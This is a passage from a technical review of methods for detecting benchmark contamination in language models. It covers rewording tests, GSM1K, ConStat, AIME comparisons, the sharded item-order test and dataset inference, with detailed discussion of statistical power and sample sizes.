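| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76% of the gain carried over to the rewordings, with a wide 95% interval of 50% to 113%. The share could be different for a large model that saw the questions once in pretraining. Part of the OLMo result also comes from the model getting much worse at everything else while the leaked items were protected from that decline. But all 16 training runs showed some gain on the unseen rewordings.

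Testing more items can't recover the gain that carries over to the rewordings, because the expected gap is the gain on the originals minus the gain on the rewordings. A larger sample only estimates this difference more precisely. For the average model here, the estimate would converge on 6 points, although the leak added 25. For StableLM, a larger sample would make the auditor more certain that the originals had no advantage.

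The part that remains visible also takes many items to detect. With the spread observed for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a one-sided test needs about 320 items for 80% power to detect a 6-point gap. If only half the benchmark leaked, the average gap falls to 3 points and the test needs about 1,270 items, nearly the whole GSM8K test set. When Opoku and Banahene audited their contaminated Qwen model on all 200 items, half of which had leaked, the gap was 0.8 points and the randomization test gave p = 0.45.

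The problem was even worse on ARC. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned StableLM on 100 questions, each followed by the text of its correct option. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 100% on the leaked originals and from 42% to 98% on the reworded questions. Relative to the unleaked items, accuracy rose by 49 and 51 points, so the leak narrowed the gap between original and reworded questions by 2 points. The rewording left the options unchanged, so a model that has memorized the text of the correct option can pick it out in either version.

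Their first attempt at this experiment failed, and accuracy on the leaked items fell by 18 points. The training records ended with the letter of the correct option, but the scoring method compared the probabilities of the option texts and never showed the model a lettered list. When they later ran the corrected procedure with no leaked items, no measured effect exceeded 2 points, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the 49-point gain.

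Leaks of reworded questions are even harder to find this way. Opoku and Banahene trained two even smaller models on rewordings of 60 items rather than the originals. Compared with models trained on related arithmetic, the gap changed by −0.2 and −1.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Such leaks can still raise benchmark scores a great deal. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that scored very high after training on reworded test questions. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) finds the same effect in models that answer questions about images.

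An auditor has to change the reference questions to recover more of the effect. The Zero-CoT Probe does this with new numbers. For ARC, Opoku and Banahene wrote versions that reworded both the question and the options. Over four training runs, the leak raised scores by about 20 points on these versions and 48 on the originals. If an auditor had used these versions as the reference set, the gap would have risen by about 28 points.

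## Comparing scores on old and newly written benchmarks

A model that has memorized an answer can still use it when the auditor rewords the question, but not on a new question with a different answer. The auditor can therefore collect new questions of the same kind and compare the model's overall scores on the two sets. Text-only access is enough, and sometimes no queries are needed because many scores are already public. The comparison is noisier because the new questions are not paired with old ones, and a lower score on the new questions may only mean that they are harder.

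### What the comparison loses without pairs

Suppose a model gets a share p₁ of n₁ old items right and a share p₂ of n₂ new ones. The two sets are separate samples, so their variances add:

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Both terms include the variation in difficulty between items, much of which cancels in a paired gap.

The table gives the formula's results for sets of several sizes, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last two rows use the sizes of the GSM8K test set and GSM1K.

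| Old and new items | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) | True gap detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 50% | 12.9 | 25 | 36 |
| 200 and 200 | 80% | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11 |
| 1,319 and 1,205 | 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,319 and 1,205 | 80% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The smaller set limits the precision of the comparison. With 30 new problems and 50% accuracy, the standard error of the score difference stays above 9 percentage points no matter how many old problems the auditor adds.

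### GSM1K and the drops of up to 8 points

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024; not the group behind PaCoST) commissioned GSM1K to test whether models had overfitted to GSM8K, and reported the work in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote all the questions without using language models, at a total cost of about $180,000.

To match GSM8K's difficulty, Zhang and colleagues showed each annotator three GSM8K questions with the same number of solution steps and had them write a new one with that number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved the question independently, and 1,375 of those passed a final quality review. The researchers then discarded 170 more so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, because larger numbers are harder for models.

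The GSM1K study tested 63 models on GSM8K and the newly written GSM1K. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which got 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1K. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new questions, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did about as well or slightly better.

An appendix gives a one-sided significance test for each model, though it labels the p-values two-tailed. Of the 63 drops, 22 are significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance if the sets are equally hard. With a second prompt, 16 are significant, and only nine models have a significant drop with both prompts. DeepSeek-Math scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1K than on GSM8K with the first prompt and 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so the first comparison probably measured little of its mathematical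 ability.

One of the nine is Pythia-12b, whose training data predates GSM8K, so a model can show a significant drop without a leak. Pythia-12b got only 2.5% to 5% of the questions right, so its drop may be due to chance or peculiar to very weak models.

The checks on difficulty were also too small to show whether the two benchmarks are equally hard. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 GSM1K questions in 15 minutes, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GSM1K is about as hard as GSM8K or slightly easier. If the two averages are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.4, so people could well be 10% slower on the new questions. Two models trained before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both sets, but at least one of them, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either, so a difference in difficulty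 would barely affect its scores.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions fully explain the drops in score. Models that assigned the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. They suggest that it learned GSM8K's solution steps indirectly, through a reward model trained on synthetic data. Another possibility is that developers choose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. The Llemma models showed little or no drop, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K questions.

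Later authors have also interpreted the drops cautiously. Opoku and Banahene say that GSM1K measures dependence on GSM8K's whole distribution, including its problem types, phrasing and answer sizes. If so, practice on thousands of similar problems could produce a drop in score without any leak.

If a model's score doesn't drop on the new benchmark, that is also only weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that Mistral filtered the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. GSM1K is no longer a safe reference set for new models, because they promised to publish it by June 2025.

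### How ConStat translates one score into another

If the new questions might be harder, the auditor can check how other models do on them. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this idea into a test. They define contamination by its effect, as a score higher than the model's results on similar questions would predict relative to other models. By that definition, a model that saw the benchmark and learned nothing from it is clean. A model whose developer picked the version with the best benchmark score can count as contaminated. "Inflation" is a better name for what the test estimates, and it works as follows:

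1. The auditor runs the suspect model and a set of reference models on the old and new benchmarks, and adds an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. The auditor ranks the reference scores on each benchmark separately, pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest and so on, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve translates a score on the new benchmark into an expected score on the old one.
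3. The inflation is the suspect's actual score on the old benchmark minus its expected score.
4. A bootstrap redraws both the items and the reference models and repeats the calculation many times.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the old one. The model actually scores 72% on the old benchmark, so the inflation is 35 points.

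Ranking the scores on each benchmark separately keeps noise from flattening the curve. A reference model that does unusually well on the new benchmark by luck will tend to do less well on the old one, so a curve fitted to each model's own pair of scores would be too flat.

The p-value for the hypothesis that inflation is zero is the share of bootstrap estimates that exceed twice their average. If the estimates are symmetric around their average, this equals the share below zero.

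The new benchmark can be a reworded version of the old one, a set of synthetic questions or an existing benchmark for the same task. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the synthetic questions, about 1,000 per benchmark, from a few examples. Generating the rewordings and synthetic questions for four benchmarks cost about $300, a tiny fraction of what GSM1K cost.

### Sample sizes and reference models in ConStat

Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models and at most 2,000 items per benchmark. They chose 2,000 because it gave tight intervals and still let them test more than 50 models within their budget. They report no experiments that vary the number of items or measure how power depends on the number of reference models.

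The closest they come is a set of simulations with clean models, mostly using 20 reference models and 1,000 items per benchmark. In one scenario with only five reference models and a curved relationship between the benchmarks, the test still gave reliable p-values, but a version without the random-guessing model did not. These simulations check for false positives, not missed contamination.

To test detection, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Phi-2 on half of each benchmark and kept 61 of the resulting models. With synthetic questions as the reference, ConStat flagged 98% of these models, compared with 71% for the best alternative. Its estimates of score inflation also closely matched the true inflation, which they measured on the other half of each benchmark (R² = 0.94).

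Most of this contamination was easy to detect. Of the 18 models trained on GSM8K, 14 had true inflation above 10 points. Two Phi-2 models had true inflation of about 6 points. ConStat estimated 6.9 points for one and flagged it (p = 0.015), but it estimated 2.3 points for the other and missed it (p = 0.21).

That is about what one would expect from the published intervals. For the public models that score above 50% on GSM8K, the one-sided 95% lower bound is typically 4 to 5 points below the estimate, which implies a standard error of 2.4 to 3 points. The true inflation would have to be about 6 to 7.5 points for an 80% chance of detection. An ordinary unpaired comparison of 1,319 old and 1,000 new items has a standard error of 2 points or less at these scores, so the difficulty correction makes the estimate less precise.

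### Can reference models rule out harder questions?

Reference models do address the simplest form of the objection. In one simulation, Dekoninck and colleagues made the new questions harder than the old ones. A plain comparison of averages flagged uncontaminated models far too often, while ConStat, which uses reference models, did not.

But the correction assumes that models with the same score on the new benchmark should get the same score on the old one. A particular set of new questions may be easier or harder for some models for reasons unrelated to contamination. The results for models tested on both GSM1K and ConStat's synthetic version of GSM8K suggest that this matters. All p-values are one-sided.

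| Model | Drop on GSM1K (points) | p | ConStat inflation (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.4 | 0.003 | 5.5 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | below 0.001 | 1.9 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 2.7 | 0.078 | 8.3 | 0.002 |
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 0.001 | −0.3 | 0.53 |

The methods agree on Llama-3-8B but disagree on the other three models. For Mistral and Phi-2, the estimates differ by about two standard errors, so chance could partly explain the disagreement. Phi-2's training data may also contribute, because Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text written by other language models, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote ConStat's synthetic questions. On ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU (a general-knowledge test), Phi-2's estimated inflation is between −5 and −6 points, so it does much better on the synthetic questions than its benchmark scores predict. A similar advantage on GSM8K could hide about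 6 points of real inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that synthetic questions are probably easier for the model that wrote them, and the same may apply to models trained on similar text.

The error can also go the other way. When Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA as the new benchmark for GSM8K, they estimated Phi-2's inflation at 36 points. They suspect the format is the cause, because MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer, while GSM8K lets the model reason first.

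Adding more items doesn't solve this problem. ConStat's bootstrap accounts for uncertainty about where the curve lies, but not for how far individual clean models typically fall from it. With enough items, a clean model 2 points above the curve will get a tiny p-value. The simulations don't test for this, because they add noise to the reference models but always place the tested model exactly on the curve.

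An auditor could allow for the scatter by computing each reference model's inflation from a curve fitted to the others, as Dekoninck and colleagues do to look for contaminated reference models. The auditor would then check whether the suspect's inflation stands out from these values. If all the reference models are clean and the suspect ranks highest among 21 models, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With fewer than 20 reference models, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, so the number of models is also a sample size that limits the test.

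Finding 20 clean reference models is difficult too. The check on the reference models flagged Mistral-7B-v0.1, Llama-3-70B and the chat version of Llama-2-70B on at least one benchmark each, and Dekoninck and colleagues removed only Mistral-7B-v0.1. Contaminated reference models raise the expected score, which hides inflation in the model being tested. If every model has gained 5 points from leaked questions, ConStat will estimate zero inflation for all of them.

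ConStat is still better evidence than a raw drop in score when the new questions have the same format as the old ones and were written by someone with no connection to the suspect model. Even then, an estimate of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence, whatever its p-value.

### Thirty-problem competitions

Mathematics competitions give auditors free new questions every year. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year across two papers, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model solves about half the problems each year, the difference between two years' scores has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the scores must differ by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant.

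*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It used human results to correct for differences in difficulty. If the 2024 exams were easier, people should have done better on them too, so an uncontaminated model should rank at about the same human percentile in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this predicts, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on another 30-problem contest, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less prominent and may be rarer in training data.

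The models answered each problem four times. Repeated runs reduce the error from randomness in the answers, but not the error from which problems the organizers happened to set. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, four runs cut the standard error of the yearly difference from 12.9 points to 9.1, and unlimited runs would cut it only to 7.5. The reduction may be smaller for real models, as Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems.

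MathArena's intervals don't account for chance differences in which problems appear on the test. Balunovic and colleagues treat the 120 answers to 30 problems as independent, which would give the yearly difference a standard error of 6.5 points. They also drew 25 sets of four answers per problem for several models and found that the scores varied little. But every set used the same 30 problems, so this comparison measures only the randomness of the answers.

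An excess of 10 to 20 points is therefore only one or two standard errors for any single model. Finding it in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were all tested on the same exams, and the 2025 problems may have been harder for models but not for people. The evidence is much stronger for QwQ-Preview-32B, whose excess is at least three standard errors and at least 20 points larger than that of most other models. Problems that were hard for every model can't explain that difference.

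The new exams may not be entirely new either. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, mostly easier ones, and of one HMMT 2025 problem. Such overlap would tend to shrink the score gap between the years.

With so few problems, it is hard to tell contamination from difficulty. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), for example, reports that one model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% of those from 2025, which were released after its training data ended. The drop is about 2.5 standard errors. The paper attributes it to harder problems, because the model finished its reasoning less often on the 2025 problems but was always right when it finished. That doesn't rule out contamination, since having seen a problem in training could also help a model finish.

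The paper does interpret some of the older results as memorization. Of the older problems on which the model did not finish its reasoning, it still got 6.6% right, compared with none of those from 2025. But the model left its reasoning unfinished on only 19 of the 2025 problems. At a 6.6% success rate, it would have a 27% chance of getting none of them right, so this comparison provides almost no evidence either way.

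MathArena now includes AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026), and developers have also adopted the new exams. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives an AIME 2026 score averaged over eight answers per problem. Even sampling many more answers doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) sampled 2,048 answers per problem to compare training methods. The method that led on AIME 2025 and 2026 scored 4.7 points lower than another on AIME 2024, which the paper left out of its main claim because the models may have seen that exam. That difference is about one and a half problems, so the reversal could easily come from which problems were on the exam.

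Comparing scores reveals little about the strongest models. GPT-5 got 95% on AIME 2025, so even a perfect score on an older AIME would be only 5 points higher. Answer length may still be informative. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet model, set to low effort, that answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems at the same positions in AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The paper treats this as a sign that the model retrieved the 2025 answers from memory, but not as proof that AIME 2026 is clean. Two pairs of problems are too few to measure contamination, but the difference is a reason to investigate further.

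## Testing whether a model prefers the published order of a benchmark

An auditor who compares a benchmark with rewritten or new questions has to assume that they are as hard as the originals. A test of item order avoids that assumption because it compares the benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) base such a test on the fact that publishers usually release a benchmark as a file with its items in a fixed order. A model trained on several copies of the file may learn which item follows which, and it will then give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The test needs access to the model's log-probabilities, but the model doesn't have to answer any questions.

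### Exchangeability and the permutation test

A dataset is exchangeable if every ordering of its items was equally likely to become the published one. This holds if the items are independent draws from one source, or if the publisher shuffled them before release. A model that never saw such a dataset will assign slightly different log-probabilities to different orders, but the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among them.

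Training on a benchmark file can make a language model assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. The model computes the probability of each token given the text before it, and shuffling changes what comes before each item without changing the item itself. If the model has memorized the file, item 12 is more probable right after item 11 than after item 640.

The simplest version is a permutation test. The auditor computes the log-probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles score higher than the published order, then

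p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

For an exchangeable dataset, this p-value controls the false-positive rate exactly, even with few items. But with m shuffles it can't fall below 1/(m + 1), however strong the memorization or large the benchmark. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. An auditor who runs 28 tests and divides the 5% level equally among them needs at least 559 shuffles per test, and the model has to process the whole benchmark for each shuffle.

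The test also requires the published order to score higher than nearly every shuffle. Some orders score higher for reasons unrelated to training, such as near-duplicates that happen to be side by side, so a few shuffles may outscore a memorized order.

### The sharded test

Oren and colleagues therefore compare the published order with the average shuffle, separately in many small parts of the benchmark:

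1. Cut the benchmark, in its published order, into blocks of neighboring items, called shards.
2. Compute the log-probability of each shard in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the shard m times and average the log-probabilities.
4. Subtract this average from the result of step 2. The difference, s, is the shard's score.
5. Run a one-sided t-test on whether the average score is above zero, where t is that average divided by its standard error.

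If the model is clean and the dataset exchangeable, s averages zero. If the model has memorized the order, most shards score above zero and t grows with the number of shards. The p-value has no minimum, so 50 shuffles per shard can give a p-value that the permutation test would need billions of shuffles to reach. However, the guarantee becomes approximate because the t-test relies on the normal approximation across shards. The proof also assumes that the items are independent.

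### Ten benchmarks inserted 1 to 100 times

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in ten test sets, which made up about 0.1% of the text. They shuffled each set first to guarantee exchangeability, then inserted between 1 and 100 copies of it. The permutation test used 100 shuffles, and the sharded test used 50 shards with about 50 shuffles each.

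| Test set | Items | Copies | Permutation p | Sharded p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 50 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| MMLU professional psychology | 611 | 50 | 0.009 | about 0 |
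| MMLU professional law | 1,000 or 1,533 | 50 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| MMLU high school psychology | 544 | 100 | 0.009 | about 0 |

(The paper gives two sizes for professional law. "About 0" means that the software returned zero.)

Both tests detected every set with ten or more copies and none with a single copy. The permutation test gave its minimum p-value for all seven detected sets, so it can't distinguish 10 copies from 100.

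Oren and colleagues trained a second model on data in which each test set appeared one, two, four or seven times. The sharded test began to detect some sets at two copies. They put the detection threshold at around four copies, but this estimate is rough because only two sets had each number of copies. They also cite earlier work in which a single copy barely affected benchmark scores, which would make the test's failure to detect sets with one copy less serious.

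### Copies mattered more than items

The p-values show why the number of copies mattered more than the number of items. BoolQ and MNLI both had 1,000 items, but with 50 shards, BoolQ's p-value at one copy corresponds to a t of about 1.0, and MNLI's at ten copies corresponds to about 8.5. If the shards stay the same length, t grows with the square root of the number of items. The largest set had about three times as many items as the smallest, which would change t by a factor of only 1.75. Raising t from 1.0 to 8.5 without adding copies would take about 70 times as many items.

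Even that may be optimistic, because the other two sets with one copy had t-values of 0.1 or less. A model trained on a single copy may have memorized almost nothing about the order for a larger sample to detect.

The amount of text doesn't explain the results either. At ten copies, TruthfulQA had a smaller p-value than MNLI, although its 1,000 items contain about 25,000 tokens and MNLI's contain 235,000.

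The experiment can't show how many items the test needs, because it never varied the size of one benchmark while keeping the number of copies fixed. Some sets of different sizes had the same number of copies, but the test detected none of them at one copy and all of them by a wide margin at 50. A useful comparison would be near the detection threshold, for example 250, 500 and 1,000 items of the same benchmark at four copies each.

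### How to divide the items into shards

Too few shards weaken the t-test because it estimates the spread of the scores from only a handful of values. The number of items is fixed, so using too many shards leaves each with few items and little order to test.

Counting neighboring pairs gives a rough idea of the second effect. In a 1,000-item benchmark, 990 neighboring pairs stay together with 10 shards, 950 with 50 shards and 800 with 200. A random shuffle also preserves slightly less than one pair per shard on average, so the published order keeps about 980, 900 and 640 more pairs than a shuffle does.

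Oren and colleagues tried between 10 and 200 shards on the six inserted sets that have 1,000 items each. They got the best results with 10 to 20 shards (50 to 100 items per shard), but used 50 shards in their main experiments. They say that the test isn't very sensitive to this choice and that they fixed the number of shards to avoid p-hacking, which here would mean choosing the number that gave the lowest p-values.

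The setting that Oren and colleagues found best may not be best for borderline cases. They compared settings by the average logarithm of the p-value, and four of the six sets, which already had p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, dominate that average. An auditor most needs to know which setting helps when p is near 0.05.

The gains from more shuffles level off at about 25 per shard, as the variance formula predicts. For a clean model, the variance of a shard's score with m shuffles is proportional to 1 + 1/m, where the 1 comes from the published order and the 1/m from the average over shuffles. The variance is therefore twice its minimum with one shuffle and only 4% above it with 25. Beyond that, only more shards or a stronger memory of the order can improve the test much.

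### Why random downsampling is especially harmful

Random sampling removes most of the order test's signal, whereas for the other statistics covered so far it only gives a noisier estimate of the same quantity. If an auditor draws 200 items at random from a 1,000-item benchmark and keeps them in their published order, only about 40 will still be followed by their original neighbor. A block of 200 consecutive items keeps 199 neighboring pairs. A random sample of 50 items keeps about 2 or 3 pairs, while a block of 50 keeps 49.

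Suppose the model has memorized only which item follows which, and that shards keep the same length and noise. If the auditor keeps a fraction f of the benchmark as intact shards, t is proportional to √f. If the auditor keeps a random fraction f of the items instead, the signal in each shard also falls in proportion to f, so t is proportional to f^1.5. Keeping a quarter of the items would therefore halve t with intact shards and divide it by eight with random items.

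In the MNLI example, ten intact shards of 20 items each would give a t of about 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.002. Two hundred random items would give a t of about 0.8 and a p-value of about 0.23, so an audit that used them would probably miss a benchmark that the model saw ten times.

This is an inference from how the statistic works, since Oren and colleagues didn't test it. They cut their sets to about 1,000 items before training, so the model was trained on the shortened sets in the same order they later tested. The calculation may also exaggerate the loss. Their model processed 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for about 80 TruthfulQA items, so it could have learned associations between items several places apart.

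The closest evidence comes from Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* They ran the sharded test on random sets of 700 texts from WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages, and varied the exposed fraction from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation between the test's score and the exposed fraction was only 0.08, compared with 0.93 for a score based on the average probability of the texts. But these passages would normally appear in a model's training data in separate articles, so there was probably no common order to memorize. The result is therefore better evidence that the test needs a memorized order than that downsampling weakens it.

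An auditor on a limited budget should sample whole shards from different parts of the benchmark and keep the order within each shard. A single long block also preserves the order, but it may cover only one topic. When a benchmark had more than 5,000 items, Oren and colleagues tested the first 5,000, which also kept adjacent items together.

### The audit of open models and multiple testing

Oren and colleagues audited LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, with 50 shards and 250 shuffles per shard. As a negative control, they used BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers and should not favor any benchmark's published order.

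Outside MMLU, testing four models on seven benchmarks gave 28 p-values. The only one below 0.05 was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. BioMedLM had a p-value of 0.795 on the same file, so Mistral's result is unlikely to come from an order that every model would prefer.

Chance is harder to rule out. If all 28 results came from clean models and were independent, at least one p-value of 0.001 or lower would appear about 3% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, raises 0.001 to 0.028. But the same audit also tested many MMLU files separately, and counting those that Oren and colleagues kept for three of the models brings the total to 157 tests and the corrected p-value to 0.16. They describe the Mistral result as at the boundary of significance and advise caution, partly because nobody can say exactly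 how many hypotheses they tried while developing the method. The result is a reason to test Mistral again on ARC with another method, but it does not prove contamination.

MMLU needed special treatment because it consists of 57 separate files, many with only 100 to 300 questions. In some files, the questions are clearly not exchangeable. On high school world history, all five models had p-values of practically zero, including GPT-2 XL, which is older than MMLU. This is probably because consecutive questions quote the same passage, which makes the published order more probable for any model.

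Oren and colleagues removed 14 files on which the test flagged GPT-2 XL or BioMedLM, then combined the p-values of the other 43 with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over the files and compares the total to a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per file. It can detect a tendency too weak to show in any single file. The combined p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA2, 0.011 for Mistral and 0.362 for Pythia.

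They call these results heuristic evidence rather than proof, because the files are not independent and the filter may have missed some non-exchangeable ones. The results do agree with the mild MMLU contamination that LLaMA2's developers had reported.

The small files also limit the test's power. If Oren and colleagues kept 50 shards here, each shard of a 100-question file held two questions, which can be ordered only two ways. They used 1,000 shuffles because the files were small, but more shuffles can't add information about a shard with only two orders.

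Oren and colleagues conclude from the insertion experiment that the test sets of most of the other benchmarks probably appeared no more than 2 to 10 times in the models' training data. This limit applies only to copies in the published order. The test can't detect a benchmark that a developer shuffled before fine-tuning on it, or a few questions quoted on a web page, because neither preserves that order. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) calls the reliance on a leaked order a strong assumption that is often violated. The test also wasn't designed to detect reworded questions, so a negative result doesn't rule out the kind of contamination that the Zero-CoT Probe is meant to detect.

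### Later audits

Later researchers have used the test on newer models, with very different results. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, ran the sharded version on 14 models and four benchmarks. Only one of the 56 p-values was below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about three. They counted that result, 0.044 for OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA, as contamination. This was harmless because they wanted to exclude any model that might be contaminated, but the p-value is no evidence of a leak.

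The TruthfulQA results are more interesting as a group, because 12 of the 14 models had p-values below 0.5, when about seven would be expected. Many models may have had slight exposure, or the published order may suit models in general, for example because it groups similar questions. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations, since all the models were given the same questions in the same order.

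Sun and colleagues also cut MMLU to 50 questions from each of 20 subjects. If they drew the questions at random, they removed most of the order the test relies on.

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, found the opposite pattern. They tested seven models on seven multilingual benchmarks, using 5,000 items per benchmark spread over its languages, and flagged 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs. At their significance threshold of 0.0013, chance would produce less than one false flag on average.

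But they report no negative control, and the benchmarks may not be exchangeable. XQuAD, for example, asks several questions about each paragraph. If these questions are adjacent, any model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A shard that spans two languages would cause the same problem, because the published order switches language once and a shuffle switches many times.

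Ahuja and colleagues compare their results with an earlier, smaller test in *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which cleared three older models on XNLI and XStoryCloze. The new test flagged all seven models on both. They conclude that newer models are contaminated by more benchmarks. That is possible, but the sample sizes also changed. Running the new settings on a model older than the benchmarks would help show whether the settings explain the difference.

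*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) shows how useful such a control can be. Xu and colleagues tested models that answer questions about medical images, using 10,000 shuffles and a correction for 27 tests. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002, but BLIP-2, a general model with no known medical training, had a p-value of 0.0016. They therefore attributed the result to the benchmark's order, which groups questions by source slide. Qwen2.5-VL's result on SLAKE-En held up, with a p-value of 0.0005 (0.0135 after correction), compared with 0.31 and 0.97 for two non-medical models.

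However, their test differs from the original. They saved one log-probability per item and say that a new set of shuffles needs only these saved numbers. This implies that the model's score for an item didn't depend on the items before it. Such a test can detect whether easy items cluster in the file, but not whether the model remembers which item comes next.

Some of the controls also look less reliable than Xu and colleagues suggest. On OmniMedVQA, another set of medical questions, they flagged all five medical and general models and treated BLIP-2 as clean because its p-value was 1.000. For a clean model and an exchangeable dataset, a p-value that rounds to 1.000 is as rare as one below 0.0005. BLIP-2's result therefore suggests that the items were not in random order, which undermines the results for the other five models too.

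A publisher can prevent these disputes by shuffling the items before release and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. The shuffle makes the items exchangeable, so the auditor doesn't need a clean model to check this. If a benchmark has already been published in a meaningful order, shuffling a new release would help only with models trained on the new version. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) groups the order test with later work that uses the random order of a model's training data to prove that another model was trained from it.

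## Dataset inference when the dataset is only as large as a benchmark

In dataset inference, the auditor measures slight signs that the model has seen each text, averages them over many texts, and compares the result with the average for similar texts the model can't have seen. Unlike the order test, this doesn't depend on the order in which the model saw the items. It requires log-probability access and a good supply of unseen texts, and the texts are usually harder to get.

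### Combining weak signs from many texts

A single text gives very weak evidence of whether a model was trained on it. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia et al., 2024) tested Min-K%, a score that averages over a text's least probable tokens, on Pythia models and their training data, the public Pile collection. On Wikipedia articles from the Pile, its AUC for telling seen texts from unseen ones was close to 0.5, the level of guessing. It had reached 0.7 on an earlier test set that compared older Wikipedia articles with articles from 2023. But the AUC was still 0.7 when Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with other older articles that the models had never seen, so the score was separating the articles by age.

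Their own method combines 52 scores:

1. The auditor collects suspect texts and a reference set of unseen texts from the same source, then divides each set into two parts.
2. On the first parts, the auditor computes all 52 scores for every text. They include the average loss, Min-K%, and the change in loss after adding typos or swapping in synonyms. A linear regression learns which scores help to tell the two sets apart.
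3. The regression then gives each text in the second parts a single score, and a one-sided t-test checks whether the suspect texts look more familiar to the model.
4. The auditor repeats this with ten random divisions and combines the ten p-values.

The regression is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text. The formula for combining the p-values is

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

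This is a strict rule. Ten p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.18, which is above the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

With 1,000 texts, Maini and colleagues' method detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile they tested, with some p-values below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The regression also needs its own texts, separate from those used in the t-test, and they set aside 1,000 for it. GSM8K's test set is too small to supply 1,000 texts for each, so an auditor would have to use fewer.

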